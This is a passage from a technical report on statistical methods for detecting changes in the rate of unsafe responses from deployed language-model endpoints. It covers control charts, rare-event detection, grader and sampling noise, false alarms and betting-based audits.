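Because the old rate appears only as a multiplier, detecting the same factor of increase takes ten times as many responses for a behavior that is ten times rarer. The expression in brackets is 0.39 for a doubling, 1.3 for a tripling and 14 for a tenfold rise, so detecting a tenfold rise takes about one thirty-sixth as many responses as detecting a doubling.

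If the rate of an unsafe behavior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the information per day at 1,000 responses a day is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 14, or 1.4. With h = 5.9, the detection delay is 5.9 / 1.4, or about 4 days. If the rate instead rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the information per day is 0.014 and the delay is about 14 months.

| Old unsafe rate | Doubling, 1,000 responses a day | Tenfold rise, 1,000 responses a day | Doubling, 10,000 responses a day | Tenfold rise, 10,000 responses a day |
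|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 days | 1 day | 2 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 months | 4 days | 15 days | 1 day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 years | 6 weeks | 5 months | 4 days |
| 1 in a million | 42 years | 14 months | 4 years | 6 weeks |

(All delays assume h = 5.9 and a chart tuned to the rise in question. A suite that runs once a day needs at least one day.)

Hospital statistics offer a check on the formula. Neuburger, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of control charts for monitoring clinical performance using binary data*, estimated delays for a CUSUM with a threshold of about 3.5 and a baseline event rate of 1%. They tuned the chart to detect a doubling of that rate, and it took an average of 750 patients to detect a doubling and 320 to detect a tripling. The formula, which divides the threshold by the chart's average rise per patient, gives about 890 and 320. It is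 therefore good enough for planning, though it may overstate the delay for small increases in the event rate.

Delays can be much longer than those in the table if the operator doesn't know p₀. After a 30-day baseline with no unsafe responses, the upper bound on p₀ is 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could be 1 in a million. If the operator uses the bound as p₀ and tunes the chart to detect a tenfold rise, the chart's sum tends to rise only when the rate exceeds about 1 in 2,600. A behavior that started at 1 in a million could become nearly 400 times more common before the chart reliably responded.

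Grading errors also delay detection. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 safe responses. When the true unsafe rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the measured rate rises only from 1.1 to 2 in 1,000, and the detection delay grows from 4 days to about 20. A person who checks every flagged response can remove most of the false positives, and at these rates would have one or two responses a day to read.

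### Charts for rare events

Medicine and manufacturing also need to detect changes in the rates of rare events, such as birth defects, surgical deaths and faulty parts. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (2008) recommends the Bernoulli CUSUM for rare health events such as congenital malformations. This is the CUSUM from the previous section, updated after each case instead of once per day. It is also commonly used to monitor surgeons' outcomes. Neuburger and colleagues give the example of deaths within 90 days of bowel cancer surgery at one hospital, with about 30 operations a month and a baseline death rate of 3%. The CUSUM raised an alarm in month 9, an EWMA in month 12 and a Shewhart chart in month 13.

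When events are rare, almost every update of a Bernoulli CUSUM records a safe result and lowers the sum very slightly. For a tenfold rise from 1 in 10,000, an unsafe response adds 2.3 and a safe one subtracts 0.0009. An operator can therefore skip the safe responses and record only the gaps between unsafe ones. Bourke (2021), in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*, gives the update for such a chart:

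C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + k − X_i)

Here X_i is the gap before the latest event, and k is a reference gap that depends on the old and new rates. The standard formula is

k = ln(μ₁/μ₀) / (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the old and new event rates. For a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, k is about 2,560 responses, and the threshold that corresponds to h = 5.9 is about 4,000. Suppose an unsafe response comes after a long quiet period, and three more follow at gaps of 900, 700 and 1,100 responses. The sum goes from 0 to 1,660, then about 3,520, then about 4,980, and the fourth unsafe response raises the alarm.

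Bourke gives tables of thresholds for such charts and shows that the thresholds also work for the Bernoulli CUSUM if the baseline rate is at most about 0.5%. The tables use values of k that differ slightly from those given by the standard formula, which reduces the average delay by up to 10%. The reduction is largest when the rise is small and the operator accepts frequent false alarms.

A chart of gaps is weak at the moment of change because the gap that contains the change tends to be long. A random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. Bourke calculates that the gap containing the change averages the old mean gap plus the new one, which is 11,000 responses in the example, even though the new mean gap is only 1,000. The first unsafe response after the change therefore usually ends a gap too long to suggest a higher rate, and the evidence comes from the unsafe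 responses that follow.

Simpler charts test each gap between events separately. The g-chart, common in hospitals, plots the number of cases between events, with limits a set number of standard deviations from the mean. These limits can't detect a rise in the rate of a rare event, because the standard deviation of the gaps is about as large as their mean. The lower limit therefore falls below zero, and no gap can cross it. Neuburger and colleagues found this, and recommend the g-chart for confirming that a rate has fallen.

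*Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* describes the T chart, which avoids the problem by basing its limit on a probability. If an unsafe response normally occurs once in 10,000 responses, an operator who accepts one false alarm a year can set the limit at about 280 responses. Any two unsafe responses closer together than that raise an alarm. A variant called the T_r chart measures the time to the r-th event instead, which makes it more sensitive, but it has to wait for several events.

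### When one unsafe response should raise the alarm

Each unsafe response adds ln r to a Bernoulli CUSUM designed to detect an r-fold rise in the unsafe response rate, as the scores in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* show. A single unsafe response therefore raises the alarm if the threshold h is no larger than ln r. For a tenfold rise, ln r is 2.3, so a chart with h = 5.9 needs at least three unsafe responses to raise the alarm.

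That threshold is too strict for the rarest behaviors. Bourke points out that changing the event rate only rescales the time axis of a gap chart. If the behavior is 100 times rarer, the detection delay and the time between false alarms are both 100 times longer. With h = 5.9 and 1,000 responses a day, a chart designed to detect a tenfold rise gives a false alarm about once every three years for a baseline rate of 1 in 10,000, and about once every 290 years for a baseline rate of 1 in a million.

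Few operators need false alarms to be that rare. If they instead raise an alarm at every unsafe response, a behavior with a rate of 1 in a million causes a false alarm about every 1,000 days. This rule detects a tenfold rise in 100 days on average, compared with the 14 months in the table. For a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000, an operator could raise an alarm when two unsafe responses occur within 18 days. That rule gives a false alarm about every two years and detects a tenfold rise in about 22 days instead of six weeks.

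As a rule of thumb, one unsafe response is enough for an alarm if the old rate would produce no more than one within the shortest acceptable ARL. For an ARL of a year at 1,000 responses a day, the old rate must be below 1 in 365,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 1.1 million responses, or three years of runs, with none unsafe to establish a rate that low. In practice, the decision to raise an alarm after one unsafe response therefore rests on a judgment about the model, and on a grader or human reviewer who almost never flags a safe response as unsafe.

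A severe enough behavior justifies an alarm however rarely it occurs. Kaur notes that a reproduced failure shows that the model can produce the harmful output, which a clean result can't rule out. For rare behaviors, a clean result is also weak evidence about the rate. Kaur considers using 520 responses to judge whether a model's unsafe rate is at an elevated level or half that level. If the elevated level is 1 in 100, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. If it is 1 in 10,000, a single failure carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

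After a first failure, the operator can send the same prompt several hundred more times to see whether the failure recurs. The suite can also keep running while someone investigates. *On sequential detection of a shift* develops a version of Page's CUSUM that uses the observations arriving after the alarm, for rare events in a process that can't be stopped immediately. Customers of an endpoint are often in this position because only the provider can restore the old model.

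### Precision and coverage

The calculations so far treat every response as having the same chance of being unsafe, but that chance varies greatly between prompts. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behavior. They find that many prompts have a small but nonzero probability, and that the few prompts with the highest probabilities often account for much of the risk. The unsafe rate in use is the average elicitation probability over all the prompts users send.

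An unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore come from very different models. In one model, every prompt might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unsafe response. In another, 99.9% of prompts might be completely safe, while the remaining 0.1% draw an unsafe response a tenth of the time. For the first model, 30,000 responses to any 200 prompts have a 95% chance of including an unsafe one. The second can produce an unsafe response only if the suite contains one of the dangerous prompts. If the operator drew the 200 prompts at random from real use, the chance that none of them is dangerous is 0.999^200, or 82%.

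Sampling the same 200 prompts more often gives a more precise estimate of the unsafe rate on those prompts, but it doesn't make the suite more likely to include a prompt that triggers the behavior. That depends on coverage, the extent to which the chosen prompts include the situations that cause trouble in use. If 200 random prompts produce no unsafe responses, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of real prompts that trigger the behavior. If 0.1% of real prompts trigger it, a suite needs about 3,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

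If the suite happens to include one dangerous prompt, it overestimates the unsafe rate. That prompt makes up 0.5% of the suite but represents only 0.1% of use, so the estimate for the second model is about 5 in 10,000, five times the true rate. Sampling more responses to the same prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics to measure this limit. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between responses to the same prompt, the effective number of responses is

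n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the example suite with a correlation of 0.5, one day's 1,000 responses are worth about 333 independent ones, and 30 days' 30,000 are worth about 397. The figure can never exceed 400, however long the suite runs. (Kaur cautions that this is an approximation. It applies to conclusions about prompts outside the suite, and doesn't reduce the suite's ability to detect a change on its own prompts.)

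Published results sometimes don't make clear whether they measure the share of prompts that fail or the share of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses per prompt. These figures can be used to estimate the share of prompts that fail, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of responses. The share of harmful responses in the sample could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts failed once, to 1.2%, if they failed every time.

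Nazeri and colleagues deliberately limit their claims to precision. They bound the probability of a harmful response to one fixed prompt, and argue that earlier work concentrated on the choice of prompt and neglected the model's randomness. The bound holds only for the settings tested. In their example, a model gave no harmful responses to a prompt at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

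An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more prompts and repeating each prompt more times. Sending 1,000 different prompts once each costs about the same as sending 200 prompts five times each, and it lowers the chance of missing a trigger present in 0.1% of prompts from 82% to 37%. The operator learns less about each prompt, but can resample any prompt that fails. For rare behaviors with unknown triggers, the wider suite seems better.

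### Prompts chosen to provoke the behavior

Some triggers are so rare that even a much larger random suite would seldom include them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random suite of 200 messages would have a 90% chance of containing none of the first kind and a 98% chance of containing none of the second. An operator would have to draw a million messages to collect about 100 that show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

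Most safety tests therefore use prompts chosen because they are likely to provoke the behavior, which can make detection much faster. Suppose a behavior occurs once in a million ordinary responses but in 1% of responses to provoking prompts, and a change in the model doubles both rates. At 1,000 responses a day, a suite of provoking prompts would detect the change in about two days, while a suite of ordinary prompts would need about 42 years.

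This argument assumes that the two rates rise and fall together. OpenAI's figures allow a rough test, because the company tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three subjects and also estimated the change in live traffic:

| Subject | Failures on difficult tests, before and after | Reduction on the tests | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
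| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Responses improved on all three subjects in both the tests and the live estimates, which supports using provoking prompts to detect a change. The size of the improvement differed more. For psychosis and mania, the tests suggest that about one failure in nine remained, while the live estimate suggests about one in three. OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to find and measure, so some of the gap may come from errors in the live estimates. All the figures also reflect deliberate training on these subjects, and an accidental change might affect difficult and ordinary conversations less evenly.

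A provoking suite doesn't directly estimate the unsafe rate in use. An 8% failure rate on difficult conversations doesn't imply any particular failure rate for users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the same warning about tests built from cases that earlier models handled badly, whose error rates are "not representative of average production traffic." To convert one rate into the other, an operator would need to know how common each kind of difficult prompt is in use and how the model responds to all other prompts.

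A test on provoking prompts that finds no unsafe responses still puts no limit on the rate in real use unless something links the two rates. In Kaur's extreme example, the behavior occurs only on prompts that are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all of real use. Kaur also compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary chats, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests resemble real attacks, which matter more for the most dangerous behaviors.

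How an operator finds prompts that provoke unsafe behavior can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of attacks that other models had written to break earlier GPT models. The earlier models refused fewer of the attacks, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed to work on them. The new model's advantage on this test therefore partly reflects how OpenAI obtained the prompts.

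The same effect can look like drift in a replay suite. Suppose an operator sends 10,000 prompts once each, every prompt has a 2% chance of an unsafe response, and the operator keeps the 200 that produce one. The unsafe rate on those prompts is 100% in the selection run and about 2% in the next run, although the model hasn't changed. The operator should discard the responses used for selection and record the baseline from new ones.

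Stronger provocation helps only up to a point, because a prompt that already draws an unsafe response 90% of the time leaves the rate little room to rise. Kaur makes a similar argument about attacks in general, using hypothetical numbers. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean responses to ordinary prompts with an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both gives no evidence either way.

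Jones and colleagues warn that searching for the most provocative prompts can produce failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real ones if the search covers the wrong kinds of attack. They propose forecasting the risk in use from the highest elicitation probabilities in a random sample, one of several methods that go beyond counting failures. An operator who only counts failures can run both a provoking suite and a random one, with a separate chart for each. Drawing the random suite from real use keeps it representative. The provoking suite's chart will usually signal first, but only the random suite can put an upper bound on how often users encounter the behavior.

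## Random sampling and false alarms

The false alarm rates so far assume that responses are independent, that each has the same chance of being unsafe, and that the operator knows this chance exactly. Real suites violate all three assumptions. Some violations make false alarms rarer, and others make them many times more frequent. The effect depends mainly on whether the noise affects each response separately or shifts all the responses in a run together.

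### Sampling and rounding

Most of the randomness is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero a model draws each token at random. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A grading model labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model, got different labels across the five tries.

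Borderline requests caused much of this variation. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, labels were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed) for 89% of copyright requests but for none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Running the suite at a lower temperature would reduce the noise, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the temperature for that purpose. One problem is that the suite would no longer measure what users see. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe response 20% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it might draw a safe response every time, even after the rate at temperature 1 had risen to 40%.

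Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the noise either. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests still received more than one label. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains part of this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see, so the differences look random to them.

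Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. With software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This software was slower in a separate test on a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only the server's operator can make this change, so it doesn't help customers of an endpoint.

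Small differences have more chances to change a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much benchmark accuracy varies for such technical reasons. With batches of 32, the standard deviation on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest was 12.6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and zero for an ordinary chat model of the same size. (The contest has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points.)

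Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the effect on the token probabilities themselves, running each prompt 50 times alongside different batches of other prompts. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. The formula that turns a model's internal scores into probabilities explains this. If only two tokens are possible, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes the probability p of the first by about

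p(1 − p) × δ

which is 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01. Rounding therefore adds the most noise on prompts where the model is already undecided.

For a suite sampled at temperature 1, rounding matters little if it affects each response separately. Suppose a prompt's chance of an unsafe response varies between 15% and 25% from one response to the next and averages 20%. Each response is then unsafe with probability 20%, so the number of unsafe responses varies as much as it would if the chance were always 20%. The count becomes noisier only if the chance rises or falls for many responses together, for example because the server is busy during the whole run.

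### Grader errors and grader updates

A language model used as a grader adds its own randomness. Larsen checked whether the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the same label to responses that were identical character for character. It gave different labels to 0.4% of identical pairs from one model and 3.6% from another. The grader ran at its default temperature, which probably contributed. Like rounding, these errors mostly affect one response at a time, so the baseline already includes them.

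A silent update to the grader is more serious because it affects every run from that day on. In Larsen's data, two graders labeled the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B marked 1,955 of them as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 2,915, or 49% more. If a grader update raised the example suite's count by the same factor, from 10 to about 15 a day, the CUSUM tuned for 1.3% would raise an alarm in about six days, even though the monitored model hadn't changed.

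Regrading stored responses, the check described earlier, would expose such an update. A sample of 1,000 responses from Larsen's data would contain about 43 that only the second grader marked as full compliance and 15 that only the first did. If the graders did not differ systematically, the 58 disagreements would split about evenly, and this split is 3.6 standard deviations from even. The check needs 1,000 calls to the grader and none to the monitored model. For rare behaviors, the stored set needs many borderline responses, because a new grader is unlikely to grade plain refusals differently.

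### Why a fixed suite varies less than the binomial formula predicts

The standard deviation of 3.15 used for the example suite comes from the binomial formula, which assumes that every prompt has the same unsafe rate. Suppose instead that there are K prompts with m responses each, so that n = Km, and that prompt i has its own unsafe rate q_i. If the responses are independent, the variance of the daily count X is the sum of the variances of the prompts:

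Var(X) = m × Σ q_i(1 − q_i)

Let q̄ be the average of the rates and V their variance across prompts. Because Σ q_i² = K(q̄² + V), the sum becomes

Var(X) = n q̄(1 − q̄) − nV

The first term is the binomial variance. V can't be negative, so if the responses are independent, a fixed suite never varies more than the binomial formula predicts. It matches the formula only if all prompts have the same rate.

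Suppose 10 of the 200 prompts in the example suite each draw an unsafe response 20% of the time and the other 190 never do. The average unsafe rate is still 1%, but the daily variance is 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8.0 instead of 9.9. The Shewhart chart with its threshold at 20 would give a false alarm about every 1,070 days instead of every 304. The operator could lower the threshold to 19 and still have an ARL of about 400 days.

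This is an advantage of reusing the same prompts. If the operator drew 200 new prompts from the same population every day and sampled each five times, some days would include more of the dangerous prompts than others. The variance would be n q̄(1 − q̄) + n(m − 1)V, or 17.5.

### Shifts that affect a whole run

The fixed suite loses this advantage if something moves all the rates together. Suppose the underlying rate is 1% on average but wobbles from day to day with a standard deviation τ. The daily count then has a variance of about

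Var(X) ≈ n p(1 − p) + n²τ²

With τ = 0.3 percentage points, the second term is 1,000² × 0.003² = 9, which brings the total from 9.9 to 18.9. If the wobble follows a normal distribution, the Shewhart chart gives a false alarm about every 40 days instead of every 304.

Larger runs can't average this noise away because the second term grows with the square of n. Without the wobble, going from 1,000 to 10,000 responses a day would reduce the standard deviation of the measured rate from 0.31 to 0.10 points. With the wobble, it falls only from 0.43 to 0.32, and even an unlimited number of responses a day would do little better than 1,000 without it. At 1,000 responses a day, the wobble roughly doubles the variance. This roughly halves the information that each run provides about a small rise, so a chart adjusted for the wobble takes about twice as long to detect one.

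The size of such shifts in practice is unclear. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a pinned version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend but did find daily and weekly cycles, which they say account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-response averages. Together, the cycles moved the average score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They propose that providers save computation when their servers are busy, but they didn't test this explanation.

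The published figures suggest that the cycles may be much smaller than this, or absent. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 from sampling alone. The study's figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so shifts shared by the ten responses could explain almost none of it. The study also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and found six that were significant, when four or five would be expected by chance.

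*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same task with GPT-4.1 over five days, including a weekend. Response times were shorter at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable. The number of failed runs varied from day to day, with five on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the paper describes as normal fluctuation.

An operator can check for shared shifts by comparing the variance of the baseline's daily counts with the binomial variance. If the shifts nearly double the variance, as in the example, a test at the 5% level detects them about 80% of the time with 30 daily counts. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over one or more whole weeks. This is sensible for a baseline even if the cycles are small, and it requires nothing extra except time.

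### An estimated baseline

Even without shared shifts, the baseline rate is only an estimate. After ten days of the example suite, or 10,000 responses, the estimate of the 1% rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so it has roughly a one in six chance of being too low by at least that much.

Suppose the operator measures a rate of 1% but the true rate is 1.1%. The CUSUM tuned for 1.3% changes each day by 0.265 × (x − 11.4), where x is the day's count. On average, it would fall by 0.38 a day at the measured rate, but it falls by only 0.115 at the true rate. This daily fall normally keeps the sum near zero. Because it is about 70% smaller, the ARL with h = 5.9 drops from about 2,700 days to about 140.

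The opposite error makes the chart slow to detect a real rise. If the true rate is 0.9%, a 30% rise takes it to 1.17%, or 11.7 unsafe responses a day. The sum then rises by only about 0.07 a day, and the alarm could take months.

The table compares these effects on the two charts from earlier:

| Departure from the assumptions | ARL of the Shewhart chart, alarm at 20 | ARL of the CUSUM for 1.3%, h = 5.9 |
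|---|---|---|
| None | 304 days | about 2,700 days |
| All unsafe responses come from 10 prompts at 20% each | about 1,070 days | about 30 years |
| The rate wobbles by 0.3 points from day to day | about 40 days | about 200 days |
| The true baseline rate is 1.1% instead of 1% | about 110 days | about 140 days |

The CUSUM suffers more from a wrong baseline because it adds up the same small error every day. (It would also suffer more from a wobble that lasted several days at a time. The table assumes that each day's shift is independent of the last.)

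A longer baseline helps, but slowly. After 30 days the standard error is 0.06 points. An error of that size still weakens the downward pull by about 40% and reduces the CUSUM's ARL to roughly 400 days. The longer baseline also delays monitoring by 20 days, and any change during those days becomes part of the baseline. Letting the baseline move with recent results reduces false alarms but can absorb slow drift, as *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) showed in simulations and a proof.

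### Repeated looks and many charts

An ordinary test repeated after every run soon gives a false alarm. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) point out in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers* that the problem is worse when the tests share data.

Requiring several positive tests before an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to when the tests share data. An earlier method by two of the same researchers compared the two halves of a sliding window of 40 batches and signaled drift after five significant results. Neighboring windows share 39 batches, so one unlucky stretch of data can produce several significant results in a row.

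Ackerman and colleagues replaced this with a change-point model that tries every possible date for the change and compares the results before and after it. Its threshold rises over time so that the probability of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays at α. The ARL is then 1/α, so an operator who wants an ARL of a year with daily runs would set α to 1/365. (An e-process can instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.)

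Running more charts produces more false alarms, just as looking more often does. An operator who monitors five behaviors on each of 15 endpoints has 75 charts. If each has an ARL of one year, the operator should expect 75 false alarms a year, or about one every five days.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of charts. For all 75 charts together to have an ARL of one year, each needs an ARL of 75 years. This adds ln 75, or 4.3, to the CUSUM threshold, which is on a logarithmic scale. Under the h / D approximation, the delay in detecting a rise from 1% to 1.3% grows from 14 days to about 25, a moderate increase for 75 times fewer false alarms.

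False alarms on different charts can be correlated. If all 75 charts use the same grader, a grader update can set off many of them in the same week. Simultaneous alarms on endpoints from unrelated providers are therefore a good reason to regrade stored responses before contacting anyone.

### A simulated month without drift

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested how often common drift detectors raise false alarms in continuous use. It used the Adult Income dataset, which has about 30,000 records of people, each with 14 columns such as age. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch of 50 to 500 records from the same data that served as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh ran each simulation five times.

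Two of the five detectors check one column at a time. The Population Stability Index (PSI), common in credit scoring, sorts a column's values into ten bins and measures how much each bin's share has changed. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a column's cumulative distributions in the old and new records. MMD and LSDD compare all columns at once, and adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones. To measure sensitivity, Singh also shifted the ages gradually by up to 20 years and calculated the share of drift days with an alarm.

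| Detector | False alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 20-year shift, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

PSI did so badly on small batches because its alarm threshold, 0.2, is the same for every batch size. With ten equal bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For a batch of 50 this is 0.18, just below the threshold, so with 14 columns to check, at least one is almost certain to exceed it. MMD gave hardly any false alarms, but it also missed every drift in the experiment.

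Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the study's tables list identical counts with and without it. The stated corrected level of 0.007 is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. A single KS test at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, several times the reported number, so the alarm rule must have been stricter than its nominal level. The PSI result is more convincing because it follows from the arithmetic.

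Singh's detectors monitored incoming data rather than a model's answers, but a replay suite with a fixed threshold would have the same problem as PSI. Suppose an operator raises an alarm whenever the measured unsafe rate reaches 1.5%, and the true rate stays at 1%. With 200 responses a day, the operator would raise a false alarm on 32% of days. With 1,000 responses, this would fall to 8%, and with 5,000, to less than 0.1%.

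### Reducing the noise

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces sampling noise but takes proportionally more compute. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, Larsen found that the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses 90% of the time, rising to 95% with three responses. At temperature 0, a single response matched 99% of the time. But extra responses don't reduce shared shifts, and they leave fewer prompts for the same amount of compute.

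An operator can remove some shared shifts by comparing the endpoint with a stored reference model, such as an open model on the operator's own hardware. Both models answer the same prompts on the same day, the same grader scores them, and the chart tracks the difference in scores. A grader update that affects both models equally cancels out, but changes in the provider's server load don't, because the reference model runs elsewhere.

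The comparison also adds the reference model's sampling noise. If both models have an unsafe rate of 1% and give 1,000 responses a day, the difference between their unsafe counts has a variance of 9.9 + 9.9 = 19.8. The endpoint alone has a slightly lower variance of 18.9 when the shared shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and it needs half as many responses. The reference model becomes worthwhile when the runs or the shared shifts are larger. With 10,000 responses from each model, the variance is 198 with the comparison and 999 without it.

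*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends computing such differences prompt by prompt. This uses the nV term in the variance formula, because differences between easy and hard prompts no longer count as noise. If both models have 10 prompts at 20% and 190 at zero, the variance of the difference is 16.0 instead of 19.8. The gain is much larger when prompts differ more, as in a test where the model nearly always passes half of them and fails the rest. Kaplan cites Wang (2025), in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

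A permutation test needs no variance formula. It pools the old and new responses, shuffles them into two groups many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. Chauvin and colleagues use such a test to compare token probabilities. But if responses from the same day tend to move together, shuffling them individually makes a bad day look like strong evidence of a change. Block permutation instead shuffles whole days, keeping each day's responses together.

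A permutation test needs many days of results. Three old days and three new ones can be divided in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result can't have a one-sided p-value below 5%. Fourteen old days and seven new ones allow more than 116,000 divisions. If the results follow a weekly cycle and the operator shuffles whole weeks, four old weeks and one new one allow only five divisions.

A permutation test limits false alarms, but it can still miss most real changes. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, applied one to changes in the text that eight models produced. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have had an effect, depending on the model.

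Whatever method the operator chooses is worth testing on a model that hasn't changed. Kaplan does this with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Kaplan also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the estimated standard error is half its true size, a three-sigma limit is really at 1.5 standard deviations, and a daily chart gives a false alarm about every two weeks. A null test can't confirm an ARL of a year without years of data, but a month of runs would reveal an error that large.

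## Experiments with deliberately changed models

The calculations so far show what a test should detect if its assumptions hold. To measure what a test detects in practice, researchers deliberately change a model, so they know when and how it changed, and count how often the test raises an alarm. Most of these experiments use small open models, which a university group can retrain, compress or replace on its own machines.

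### A betting test for changes in behavior

Richter and colleagues test whether a model's scores on one behavior still follow nearly the same distribution as before, a problem they call behavioral shift auditing. Their test is an e-process. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of W = 1 and repeats six steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. Score both responses from 0 to 1, which gives b for the baseline and b′ for the current model.
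3. Convert the scores into bets with φ, a small neural network that learns to give higher values to scores typical of the baseline.
4. Multiply W by the payout S.
5. Raise an alarm if W has reached 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit on false alarms.
6. Otherwise, retrain φ on all the results so far and go on to the next prompt.

The payout is

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

where ε is the tolerance. Suppose ε is zero and φ gives 0.1 to an inoffensive response and −0.1 to a toxic one. If the baseline response is inoffensive and the current one toxic, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.2. In the opposite case it shrinks by a factor of 0.8, and if both responses are of the same type it stays the same. On an unchanged model the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely, so the auditor can't expect a profit. Seventeen mismatches of the first kind with none of the second would raise the wealth above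 20.

The auditor bets using a network trained only on earlier prompts, so the bet can't be fitted to chance differences in the current pair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however long the test runs.

A positive ε reduces every payout. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two score distributions as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the expected payout is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. With ε = 0.0038, the reduction divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so a difference leads to an alarm only if the gains from betting on it more than offset this loss.

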